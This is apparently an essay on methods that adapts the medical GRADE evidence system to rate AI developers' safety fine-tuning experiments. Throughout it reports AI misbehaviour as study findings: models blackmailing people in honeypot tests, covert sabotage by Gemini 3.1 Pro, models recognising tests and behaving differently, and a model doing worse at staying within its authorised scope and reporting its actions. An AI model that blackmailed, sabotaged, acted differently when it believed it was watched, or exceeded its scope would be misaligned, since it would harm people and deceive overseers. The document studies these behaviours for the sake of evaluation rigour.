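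An AI developer can exactly duplicate a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. If the developer trains one copy on difficult advice and leaves the other alone, the two were identical before the treatment. The developer can then see how the same model turns out with and without the treatment, which a doctor can never do with a patient. Most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* have this form, and they are better than a randomised trial on prognostic imbalance.

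The comparison gives the trained copy of Sonnet 4 an advantage, even though the two copies started out identical. Kutasov and colleagues worked through many variants of their datasets, which they call one of the most important parts of their work, while the untouched copy had no such attention. A drug company would gain a similar advantage if it tried twenty formulations of its own drug and compared the best one with a rival's standard tablet, even if the patients in the two groups were perfectly matched.

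Chance also enters after the copying, because training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models, so with only one run per dataset, part of any difference may be luck. Machine-learning researchers often don't examine this. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, which means selecting which parts of an AI system, or which of several models, should handle a task. Only 25% of the empirical papers reported how much the results varied between seeds.

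Hooijmans and colleagues note that when researchers house animals together, the proper unit of the experiment can be the cage rather than the animal. For a training method, the unit is the training run. Testing one trained model on ten thousand prompts can measure its behaviour very precisely, but it does not show what a second run would have produced.

Neither problem is a reason to treat the experiment as observational. Trials can also have badly chosen comparisons or too few patients, and GRADE makes deductions for these flaws.

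### Comparing one release with the next

The other kind of evidence for Anthropic's methods is the record of its released models, which runs from frequent blackmail in Claude Opus 4 to none since Haiku 4.5. These models are not copies of one checkpoint, and Anthropic changed much else in their training over the same period.

The closest medical design is a single-arm trial with historical controls, in which every patient gets the new treatment and researchers compare the results with those of earlier patients. Guyatt and colleagues almost always rate such evidence as very low, because patients and their care may have changed in the meantime and the researchers cannot adjust for these changes.

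Core GRADE makes an exception for harms that occur only in people who had the treatment. One study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. It had no comparison group and did not need one, because a bowel almost never perforates by itself in a given month. Guyatt and colleagues consider such a study high-certainty evidence.

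The same argument does not show that the new training methods caused the fall in blackmail in the release record. Models may not stop blackmailing people by themselves, but other parts of the training could also have lowered the rate. In Anthropic's own experiment with Haiku-class models, the version that had no constitutional documents also became better behaved during reinforcement learning, so other parts of the training can evidently reduce misbehaviour. The release record cannot separate their effect from that of the new methods.

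### Precedents outside clinical trials

Hooijmans and colleagues start randomised animal experiments at high and treat missing or poor randomisation as a risk of bias. They still rated the probiotics evidence on deaths very low, taking off one level for risk of bias, one for imprecision, and one because rats with induced pancreatitis are an indirect guide to patients.

Other reviewers disagree about where animal evidence should start. *GLP-1 and GIP receptor agonists in the treatment of Parkinson’s disease*, the plan for a review of animal and human studies, starts well-designed animal experiments at high because random allocation removes much of the confounding. *The Ergogenic Effect of Caffeine in Rodents* starts at low, which it describes as conventional for animal studies, and ends at very low for caffeine's effects on performance.

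*Efficacy of Dang Gui Shao Yao San in treating vascular dementia*, a review of animal studies of a herbal medicine, starts the evidence at high certainty and ends at moderate for most outcomes. The reviewers took off one level for risk of bias and none for indirectness. Moderate may be a fair rating for a claim about animals, but it would be far too high for a claim about people with dementia. If the evidence had started at low, the same deduction would have brought it to very low.

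Guideline bodies differ on which studies start at high certainty. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, starts both randomised and non-randomised trials at high, and only observational studies at low. Core GRADE starts all non-randomised studies at low. It builds residual confounding into that starting level, whereas the ROBINS-I tool counts it as a risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues say that both approaches should give the same final rating.

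Brozek and colleagues set no starting level for modelled evidence. Participants at the 2017 workshop that led to their paper agreed that all of GRADE's domains apply to modelled evidence, but left the detailed criteria for later work.

Mai and colleagues' review of routing methods is the nearest precedent in machine learning. They start descriptive findings, such as how routing systems are built, at high certainty. Claims that one family of methods outperforms another start at low certainty, because the evidence is observational and each paper chose its own baselines. All of these comparative claims end at low or very low certainty.

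Mai and colleagues' low starting level suits their question, because they were comparing results across papers that used different benchmarks, measures and baselines, and no experimenter had held the other conditions constant. This design is much weaker than training two copies of one checkpoint in the same laboratory. Their concern about baselines still applies to Anthropic, which also chose its own comparisons. But they assess the choice of baselines again under risk of bias, so the same flaw can lower a claim's rating twice. Guyatt and colleagues warn against this sort of double counting when tools for assessing bias include items that belong to other domains.

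### Should controlled training comparisons start at high?

The main argument for starting at high is that GRADE starts non-randomised studies at low because the groups being compared may differ in prognosis. Copies of one checkpoint cannot differ in this way. The remaining weaknesses, such as uneven tuning, a lenient grader or an artificial test, each fall under a GRADE domain, where reviewers can rate the evidence down for them.

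A low start would also make the scale less useful. Almost any single-developer study would lose at least one level and be rated very low, so readers could no longer use the rating to tell a controlled experiment from a comparison of successive releases. And because Core GRADE lets reviewers rate up only non-randomised evidence, a low start would let them raise the rating for a large effect, which is easy to produce in a test that the developer designed.

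However, a high start relies on reviewers to find the flaws and lower the rating for them. The dementia review shows how much can depend on one deduction that reviewers do not make. Reviewers also need good reporting to find flaws, and even in the probiotics example the risk of bias was unclear in most studies because the researchers had described their methods poorly. If a developer does not publish its discarded datasets or failed runs, outsiders have little basis for lowering the rating. A low start would protect readers from flaws that reviewers cannot see.

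Random allocation takes a decision away from the investigator, whereas a developer that copies a checkpoint still makes every decision, including which checkpoint and data to use, what to compare and when to stop. This is a further objection to a high starting level, but GRADE starts randomised trials high because their groups are balanced, and drug companies also choose their doses and comparisons.

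The case for high is stronger when the report documents the comparison well enough for a reviewer to check it. The following starting levels are proposals and not part of GRADE:

| Comparison | Closest medical design | Proposed start |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one checkpoint that differ only in the training under study, with the data, dose and later training described | Randomised trial | High |
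| Copies of one checkpoint, with other differences in training or too little detail to rule them out | Non-randomised study | Low |
| Models from different developers, only some of which used the method | Cohort study | Low |
| Successive releases from one developer | Single-arm trial with historical controls | Low, then almost always very low |

Under this scheme, the Sonnet 4 experiments start at high for both the narrow and middle claims, because the starting level depends on the study's design, not on how ambitious the claim is. The difference between the claims matters later, when reviewers compare the tests with the situations each claim covers. The broad claim can draw on the experiments and on the release record, which is already rated very low. If the broad claim includes a number of harmful acts prevented, it stays at very low whichever evidence reviewers use, because the baseline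 is unmeasured.

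## Risk of bias when the developer owns the method and the tests

A high starting level is only safe if reviewers then look hard for flaws, and much of that work falls under risk of bias.

Guyatt and colleagues list the safeguards that matter most in a randomised trial. Patients are assigned to treatments at random, and the people enrolling them cannot find out the next assignment in advance. The patients, their carers and the people who collect, judge and analyse the data do not know who received which treatment. Few outcomes are missing. Problems that usually matter less include giving extra care to only one group, reporting one result picked from several, and stopping the trial early because the drug seems to work.

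Reviewers do not have to penalise every missing safeguard. With ROBUST-RCT, a checklist that Guyatt and colleagues favour, they ask whether the trial had the safeguard and, if not, whether its absence probably distorted the result. For example, failing to blind the participants does not bias a trial in newborn babies. The same two questions apply to training experiments.

### Uneven effort and chosen scores

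In a clinical trial, hiding the next assignment stops a doctor from steering healthier patients towards the new drug. A developer comparing two copies of one checkpoint cannot favour one in this way, because the copies start out identical. But it can put more work into one of them, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the trained copy of Claude Sonnet 4. A developer could make the comparison fairer by giving a rival training method the same number of attempts.

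The researchers also chose among results. Their appendix lists eight instructions they tested with the synthetic honeypots, and the misbehaviour rate of about 3% comes from the best one. The best of several noisy scores usually slightly overstates the true performance. As an invented example, suppose eight datasets all lower misbehaviour to exactly 5%, and each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point. On average, the lowest of the eight measurements will be about 3.6%.

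An error of that size cannot explain a fall from 22%, but it could determine which dataset scores higher in a close comparison, such as the one between difficult advice and the largest honeypot set. The remedy is to use one group of scenarios to pick the best dataset and another to measure the score that is reported.

Guyatt and colleagues treat choosing which of several results to report as a risk of bias in the individual study. If the investigators never report the outcome at all, the problem is publication bias.

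### Models that recognise a test

Blinding patients means hiding which treatment they received. A model may detect that it is being tested even without information about which dataset it was trained on. This is closer to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because researchers are watching, than to a failure of blinding.

Leading models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

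These scores are best read as upper limits, because the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested. A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted.

Smaller models do worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models. Twenty-four beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some seemed to recognise only the format. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the level of guessing, on prompts where a benchmark-like format no longer gave away the answer.

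A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models with different framings. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. This does not fit the idea that models behave well only when they think someone is watching. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B.

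Anthropic's staff found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were related to evaluations, and suppressed them. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this sometimes made misaligned responses more common, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a rise from 0% to 8%. In a similar experiment on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card. Suppressing a pattern may also disturb other behaviour, so the rate in real use may not be 8%.

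Comparing two copies of a model can give a biased result if training changes only one copy's awareness of being tested. Training on synthetic honeypots could plausibly do this, since the training data contain thousands of similar traps, each followed by good behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both had such training, and both often produced text saying that they were in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks by Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. This does not show that the honeypots caused the increase, because the training included much else.

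A developer could measure awareness of being tested in both copies, but Kutasov and colleagues do not report this for their experimental models. They publish a sample of reasoning from a model trained on difficult advice, in which the model weighs five options and rejects blackmail without suggesting that the scenario might be fake. One transcript is weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test, especially since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

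The following rule is a proposal and not part of GRADE. Reviewers should treat a model's awareness of being tested as a risk of bias when it may differ between the two copies being compared. Awareness that both copies share makes the test less like real use, so reviewers should count it under indirectness instead. Otherwise they could deduct twice for the same problem.

### Graders built by the same developer

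An assessor who knows which patients took the drug can hardly bias a count of deaths but can easily bias a rating of pain. Safety evaluations also vary in how easily an assessor can bias them. Most readers of a transcript would agree on whether the model sent a blackmail email, but they would agree less on how deceptive it was on a scale from 0 to 100%, the kind of score the automated alignment assessment uses.

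The choice of grader can change a study's conclusion. Nayan and colleagues examined 140 combinations of model and framing. Only one showed a statistically significant change in compliance when they graded the responses by keyword search, but 21 did when a language model did the grading.

*LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes studies in which language models acting as judges gave higher grades to models from their own family. These judges can also prefer longer answers, or answers with a particular style or certain keywords.

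Training on difficult advice used answers that Claude had rewritten, and it taught Claude Sonnet 4 to explain its ethical reasoning. A Claude grader might give that style higher scores even if the model's conduct were no better. Hiding the model's name from the grader would not help, because the style would still be visible.

The size of this preference is unclear. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts of real use, the average score for "this is an evaluation" was 0.498 within a family and 0.521 across families. The gap is small, but the models were judging whether a transcript came from an evaluation, not whether the behaviour in it was good.

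UK AISI proposes a statistical model that estimates the grader's influence together with the result, for example by including whether a human or a language model graded each answer. A developer could also use another company's model as the grader. Lynch and colleagues, most of whom work outside Anthropic, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify their transcripts. This removes any bias Claude may have towards Claude's answers, but not a bias towards long answers that both companies' models might share.

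Another weakness of the automated assessment is that the auditor adapts to each reply, so two models never face quite the same conversation. Guyatt and colleagues count differences in how investigators assess the groups as one of their less important items.

### Missing runs

An evaluation can lose outcomes when runs crash, when the grader cannot classify a response, or when the developer sets a scenario aside, much as a trial loses them when patients drop out. Discarding bad transcripts from the training data does not count as losing outcomes, because it is part of the treatment.

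The clearest example is Haiku 4.5, whose system card omitted the full agentic misalignment results. Anthropic explained that the suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, so the model had probably recognised even the variants it did not comment on. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but omitting them prevents readers from judging them.

Reviewers can assume the worst about missing runs and check whether the conclusion still holds. Suppose a developer runs a honeypot 1,000 times, drops 50 of the runs and finds misbehaviour in 10 of the other 950, a rate of 1.1%. If the model misbehaved in all 50 dropped runs, the rate across all 1,000 runs would be 6%. The developer could still claim that training lowered the rate from 22%, but not that it nearly eliminated misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not report how many runs they excluded, if any.

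### Training data that resembles the test

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, uses the term "Goodharting" for when a model learns to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way, so that its score no longer reflects its behaviour in comparable situations. This can happen when a developer trains directly on the evaluation, or repeatedly adjusts the training and checks the score, especially when there are many things to adjust. Because a drug cannot learn what a trial will measure, Core GRADE has no item for this problem.

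Among its precautions, Anthropic says it did not build copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations to train that model. It also follows the common machine-learning practice of separating training, validation and test sets. The training set is used to change the model, the validation set is a simple test that staff use repeatedly while developing a remedy, and the test set consists of audits and monitoring that they do not use in this way.

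By that division, the honeypots in *Teaching Claude Why* are a validation set, because the researchers used them to choose among datasets. The automated assessment is closer to a test set, so it is better evidence about generalisation, even though its grading is more subjective.

Precautions can also fail. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the code that assigned rewards access to the model's written reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Evaluators often read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could make that reasoning less informative. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model, and an outsider would probably never have discovered the error.

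### Test material in pretraining

Test questions, or discussions of them, can also end up in pretraining text. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, describes the case of Tabula-8B, a language model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its developers reported that it beat two specialised methods by 5 to 15 percentage points when given only a few examples. Other researchers later found overlap between its training and test data that the usual checks had missed. When they trained the same base model to follow instructions, without showing it any tables, it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy.

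Leaks do not always change scores this much. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* corrected its scores after a better check found more solutions that the test's designers had not intended. Marking three of them wrong lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. When Anthropic reran 11 flagged problems from a multi-agent version with the leaks blocked, the system still solved eight.

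Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study. This is a strong safeguard because it rules out exposure to the published study during pretraining as an explanation for the results. It does not protect against data that the researchers designed later with the test in mind.

Later models may lack this protection. Developers can exclude some tests from training data by searching for canary strings, unique sequences of characters that researchers put in test files. Anthropic uses them for public datasets. But a newspaper article about the executive's affair and the threatened blackmail would not contain the string. The effect of training on such an article is hard to predict. A model might learn to recognise the test, or it might learn that AI systems in its position blackmail people.

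### A checklist for machine learning

Rezaee was reviewing whether general language models can replace specialised ones for data such as tables and graphs, and argued that clinical checklists do not suit that question because they assume a treatment with an effect. Rezaee therefore designed a new instrument, SRB-6, and used it to rate 43 studies:

| SRB-6 domain | What the reviewer asks | Low risk | High risk | Unclear |
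|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adequacy | Did the study include a strong, well-tuned specialised competitor? | 21 | 6 | 16 |
| Information parity | Did both systems have the same relevant information? | 12 | 4 | 27 |
| Budget parity | Did the study match computing, model size or data, or at least report them? | 4 | 2 | 37 |
| Contamination control | Did it address overlap between pretraining and test data? | 4 | 1 | 38 |
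| Construct validity | Did the score measure the property that the study claimed? | 15 | 4 | 24 |
| Evaluative independence | Did anyone other than the method's inventors test it? | 26 | 17 | 0 |

In 17 of the 43 studies (40%), only the system's own authors had evaluated it. Risk of bias from contamination was rated unclear in 88% of the studies. Only one was rated high risk, partly because Rezaee's criterion requires a later audit to have found contamination, so a study that nobody has audited can be rated no worse than unclear.

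Across all six domains, 55% of the 258 ratings were unclear. Rezaee stresses that "unclear" describes the reporting and does not mean that a study was bad. A single assessor made all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second assessor would have agreed.

Safety fine-tuning has the form of a treatment with an effect, so Core GRADE's items fit it better than they fit Rezaee's studies. SRB-6 is still useful for the criteria it adds, especially those on contamination and independence.

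### Is ownership itself a bias?

SRB-6 rates a study as high risk on independence if only the inventors tested the system, however well they tested it. Core GRADE has no item for independence. Guyatt and colleagues treat industry funding as a reason to suspect publication bias.

The main reason to add an ownership item is that reviewers can see who owns a test but often cannot see the flaws that ownership encourages. A developer makes hundreds of small choices about prompts, datasets, graders and when to stop, and all of them may favour the product even if each is defensible. Only outsiders found the problem with Tabula-8B. Only three of Rezaee's 43 studies were rated low-risk in at least four domains and high-risk in none. All three were independent re-analyses or experiments that removed parts of existing systems, and none introduced a new system.

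Ownership is a motive for bias, while the items in Core GRADE describe how bias gets into a result. An owner who fixes the test in advance, tunes both methods equally and hides the labels from the grader has prevented several kinds of bias that a careless outsider would let in. If reviewers deduct for uneven tuning and again for ownership, they may count one flaw twice, and a third time under publication bias. A fixed penalty for ownership would also give developers less reason to improve their studies, since blind grading could not recover the lost level of certainty.

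The objections to a separate item are stronger, but the problem of hidden flaws remains. A reasonable compromise, again a proposal and not part of GRADE, is for reviewers to rate an item as high risk when the developer owns the method and the tests and its report does not show whether the relevant safeguard was in place. This is harsh, given how little machine-learning papers usually report, but the developer has the missing information and can often avoid the penalty by publishing it.

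### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. The exchange was unusual because the company that built a model did not choose the test or the grader.

Some results favoured the other company's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models did best when a user's message conflicted with instructions the models had been given. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models harder to trick into breaking their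 rules than general chat models. This agreement is more convincing than two results from the same company would be, because it comes from rivals using separate tools.

But an outside tester can introduce new biases. OpenAI's staff found the conflicting messages by attacking particular models, then replayed the same messages to the others. The test therefore concentrated on weaknesses of the models they had attacked and could miss weaknesses specific to Claude.

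The grading had a similar problem. One test asked 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. OpenAI's automatic grader misgraded every model at times, but the Claude models more often, typically when a model redirected the user instead of refusing outright. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

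The exchange also tested finished models rather than training methods. Neither company had a copy of the other's model without the safety training, so neither could measure the training's effect. To test the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic would have to give another organisation Sonnet 4 both with and without that training, preferably unlabelled.

### From single studies to the whole body of evidence

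Core GRADE users rate each study as having a low or high risk of bias, and usually lower the certainty of the evidence if high-risk studies dominate the combined result. Guyatt and colleagues suggest a threshold of 55% or 65% of the statistical weight, with more precise studies getting more weight. In a review of an antibiotic for gum disease, three high-risk trials had 85% of the weight, and the reviewers lowered the certainty.

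If studies at low risk of bias carry at least 35 to 45% of the weight, reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days in the high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not rate down. In a review of colostrum, the first milk after birth, for preterm babies, those given it reached full feeding 4.2 days sooner in the low-risk trials and 3.5 days sooner in the high-risk trials. The flaws had apparently affected the results little, so the reviewers used all the trials and did not rate down.

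When all the studies come from a single developer, reviewers can rarely compare studies at high risk of bias with studies at low risk. If the studies share the same graders, tuning habits and gaps in reporting, they are all at high risk for the same reasons, and more studies with the same problems would not make the comparison possible. One good outside study could make a large difference by giving reviewers a low-risk result to compare with the developer's.

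The usual way of weighting studies could give that outside study very little weight, because running more prompts is so easy. If a developer tested its models on a million prompts and an independent group used 10,000, weighting by the number of prompts would give the independent study about 1% of the weight. Reviewers should count training runs instead, since these are the real units of the experiment. If the developer trained three models and the independent group trained two, the independent study would get 40% of the weight, enough for a comparison. Counting training runs is also a proposed change to the rule.

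### The direction of the bias

Reviewers need not rate down the evidence if the bias would have worked against the result. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, clinicians knew who had received it, which should have made them more likely to blame it for symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects. The reviewers did not rate down this evidence, and Guyatt and colleagues agree with them.

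Most of the biases described here would make safety training look better than it is, but the effect of evaluation awareness is less predictable. Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models in a scenario where an AI could secretly sabotage a research project. Suspicion of a test appeared most often in Gemini 3.1 Pro's outputs, in 12 of 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only model that repeatedly committed covert sabotage, doing so in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show that suspicion made any difference.

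A model may misbehave because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. If the untrained copy of Sonnet 4 treated the honeypots as fiction, its misbehaviour rate of 22% might be higher than it would be in a real crisis. The training would then have less misbehaviour to prevent in real use than in the test.

One result in *Teaching Claude Why* resembles the primaquine case. Training on synthetic honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on the broader assessment, even though a lenient grader or extra tuning would have tended to produce an improvement. Reviewers could therefore reasonably choose not to lower the certainty of that negative finding. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic also wanted to show that the difficult-advice data was better, so it had less reason to optimise training on the honeypot data.

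### Rating the main case

For the comparison of Sonnet 4 with and without training on difficult advice, the items come out as follows:

| Core GRADE item or addition | Counterpart in training | Risk on the honeypots | Risk on the automated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Equal tuning of both copies | High | High |
| Blinding of participants | Equal awareness of being tested | Unclear | Unclear |
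| Blinding of assessors | A grader that does not favour one copy | Low, since the acts are fairly plain | High, since Claude gave subjective scores |
| Missing outcomes | A full account of excluded runs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Choice among results | Choosing the dataset on a separate test | High | Lower than on the honeypots |
| Addition: training close to the test | Training data unlike the test | Low for format, though the researchers aimed the data at the same fault | Low |
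| Addition: test in pretraining | Pretraining that ended before publication | Low | Unclear |

Guyatt and colleagues let reviewers decide how many high-risk items make a study high-risk, and consider a threshold of one or two reasonable. If unclear items count as high-risk, as proposed above, both measurements are high-risk under either threshold. Anthropic ran all the experiments, so high-risk studies carry 100% of the weight. The biases mostly make the training look more effective, so their direction gives no reason to avoid lowering the rating.

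The evidence for the narrow claim, that training on difficult advice reduces misbehaviour in the honeypots, should be rated down one level rather than two, because neither picking the best of several scores nor extra training in the same format can explain a fall from 22% to about 1%.

The middle claim, about simulated work unlike both the training and the honeypots, depends on the automated assessment and should also lose at least one level. Whether it should lose two is a close call. The grader did not give high scores to everything Anthropic had trained, since the honeypot-trained models did poorly. But it may have scored the difficult advice answers higher because of their style, which could explain some of the difference. Anthropic could test for this without training another model by having people or another company's model regrade the same transcripts.

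## Unpublished results and publication bias

Publication bias is harder to assess than flaws in a published study, because reviewers can only guess at what went unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues describe three ways a disappointing result can stay unpublished. Researchers may not submit it because they think journals will find it uninteresting, editors and peer reviewers may reject it on those grounds, or a company that paid for the study may suppress it to protect a product.

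An AI developer that publishes on its own blog doesn't have to persuade an editor, so the second cause of publication bias largely disappears. The third is the main worry when the developer also owns the method.

### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

Drug companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a new drug approved. Its files therefore include trials that never reached a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with what doctors could read:

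| FDA's view of the result | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | n/a | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The published results made the drugs look 32% more effective overall, and between 11% and 69% more effective individually. The comparison could not show whether the companies, the authors or the journals were responsible for the difference.

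In another case, unpublished data changed the verdict on a drug. *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (2010) covered 13 trials with 4,098 patients and included unpublished data from the manufacturer, Pfizer. Results for 74% of the patients were unpublished. The published trials overstated reboxetine's benefit over placebo by up to 115% and understated its harms. With all the data, the reviewers concluded that the drug was ineffective and potentially harmful.

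### How Core GRADE detects missing studies

Sometimes reviewers know that a relevant study exists but cannot get its results. Guyatt and colleagues advise them to rate down the evidence if the study is large enough to change the overall result substantially.

Reviewers can look for missing studies by drawing a funnel plot, a chart with one dot per study. The horizontal axis shows the effect size and the vertical axis shows the study's precision. Large, precise studies should cluster at the top, near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly below them, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one bottom corner is empty. In a review of probiotics for infectious diarrhoea, several small studies showed larger benefits than the large studies, while only one showed a smaller benefit.

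An empty corner in a funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias. Small studies may be more biased, or their staff may deliver the treatment more faithfully. Statistical tests of the plot need at least ten studies, and Guyatt and colleagues prefer at least ten for judging it by eye too.

A funnel plot can also look normal when many studies are missing. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, plotted only the 51 published trials of the 74 in the FDA comparison. They saw no asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, though the plots averaged only about four trials each.

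They also tried to correct for the missing trials statistically. One of their models cut the estimated effect of fluoxetine from 0.271 standard deviations to 0.004. But fluoxetine had no unpublished trials, and its effect in the FDA's data was 0.256. Their other model came closer to the FDA's figures for many of the drugs, but a reader without those figures would not have known which model to believe.

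Reviewers can also suspect missing studies without direct evidence of them. Under Core GRADE, they should consider rating down if all the available studies are small and industry sponsored most or all of them. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, where 11 industry-sponsored trials, each with between 40 and 234 participants, found large reductions in bleeding and pain. In an answer published by Clarity Research, Guyatt adds that reviewers can raise this concern even with only one study.

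Reviewers using Core GRADE rate publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and lower the certainty of the evidence only in the second case. There is no option for "absent", which would be hard to prove.

### How often sponsored studies favour the sponsor

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017 version) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results that favoured the product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second.

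Ordinary flaws in method did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. Professor Bero, one of the reviewers, said there was no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases" (University of Sydney, 2017).

This is evidence that the usual risk-of-bias items can miss some effects of ownership on a study, and it supports treating gaps in a developer's report with suspicion. It does not show how much of the difference comes from unpublished studies, since companies may also choose weak comparisons or test products that are more likely to work.

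More recent figures have the same limitation. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). All of these trials were published and heavily cited, so the figures cannot show how many others failed.

### Training runs that outsiders cannot count

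Researchers could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had a file on each one. Outsiders have no comparable record of safety fine-tuning experiments. A developer can train a model, look at the scores and abandon the experiment without anyone else knowing it took place.

Funnel plots would not reliably reveal unpublished results, even if a developer published ten experiments. In medicine, large trials are hard to hide because they involve many hospitals and patients, so the missing studies tend to be small. In AI research, testing a model on more prompts makes the result more precise with little extra effort, and a developer can withhold an experiment with a million prompts as easily as one with a hundred. The missing results could therefore come from any part of the funnel, and the plot might still look symmetrical.

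Core GRADE's warning about small industry-funded studies has the opposite problem, because it would apply to almost all published work on safety fine-tuning. Nearly all of that work is small if size is measured by the number of training runs, and a developer often did all of it. Reviewers would then write "strongly suspected" for publication bias every time, which would amount to a fixed penalty for developer-run studies.

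Withholding a whole study is also different from selective reporting within a study, which Core GRADE counts as a risk of bias. Both happened with the antidepressant trials. Twenty-two unfavourable trials were not published, and 11 others were published with a favourable result in place of the unfavourable one.

A similar distinction applies to training methods. A developer that tries eight datasets on one model and reports only the dataset with the best score has selected a result. If it then uses that dataset on four other models, sees no improvement and does not mention them, it has withheld studies. If misbehaviour fell by 20 percentage points in the published model, the average fall across all five models would be only 4 points, and a reader would wrongly expect the method to work on a sixth.

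### Developers that publish bad news

Developers do publish some unfavourable results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported "early negative results" from training on documents about well-behaved AI systems, which did not meaningfully improve the model's behaviour. This is the most relevant kind of evidence against publication bias because it concerns a training method that failed. But other researchers had proposed the method and supplied the documents, so OpenAI had less reason to hide the failure than if it had been promoting its own method.

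System cards also contain adverse findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and tells readers to consider its remaining failures and the limits of monitoring. Anthropic has disclosed training errors and Claude Opus 4's blackmail. These disclosures count in the companies' favour, but they mostly concern how a model behaves, and a company can disclose a model's faults without reporting the remedies that did not work.

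OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a developer will act on a bad result, because OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting its actions.

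OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it earlier that day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026), so it is unclear whether the company would have announced the result unprompted. To use the result as evidence, reviewers would also need the scores, the number of runs and details of how the model's training differed from its predecessor's.

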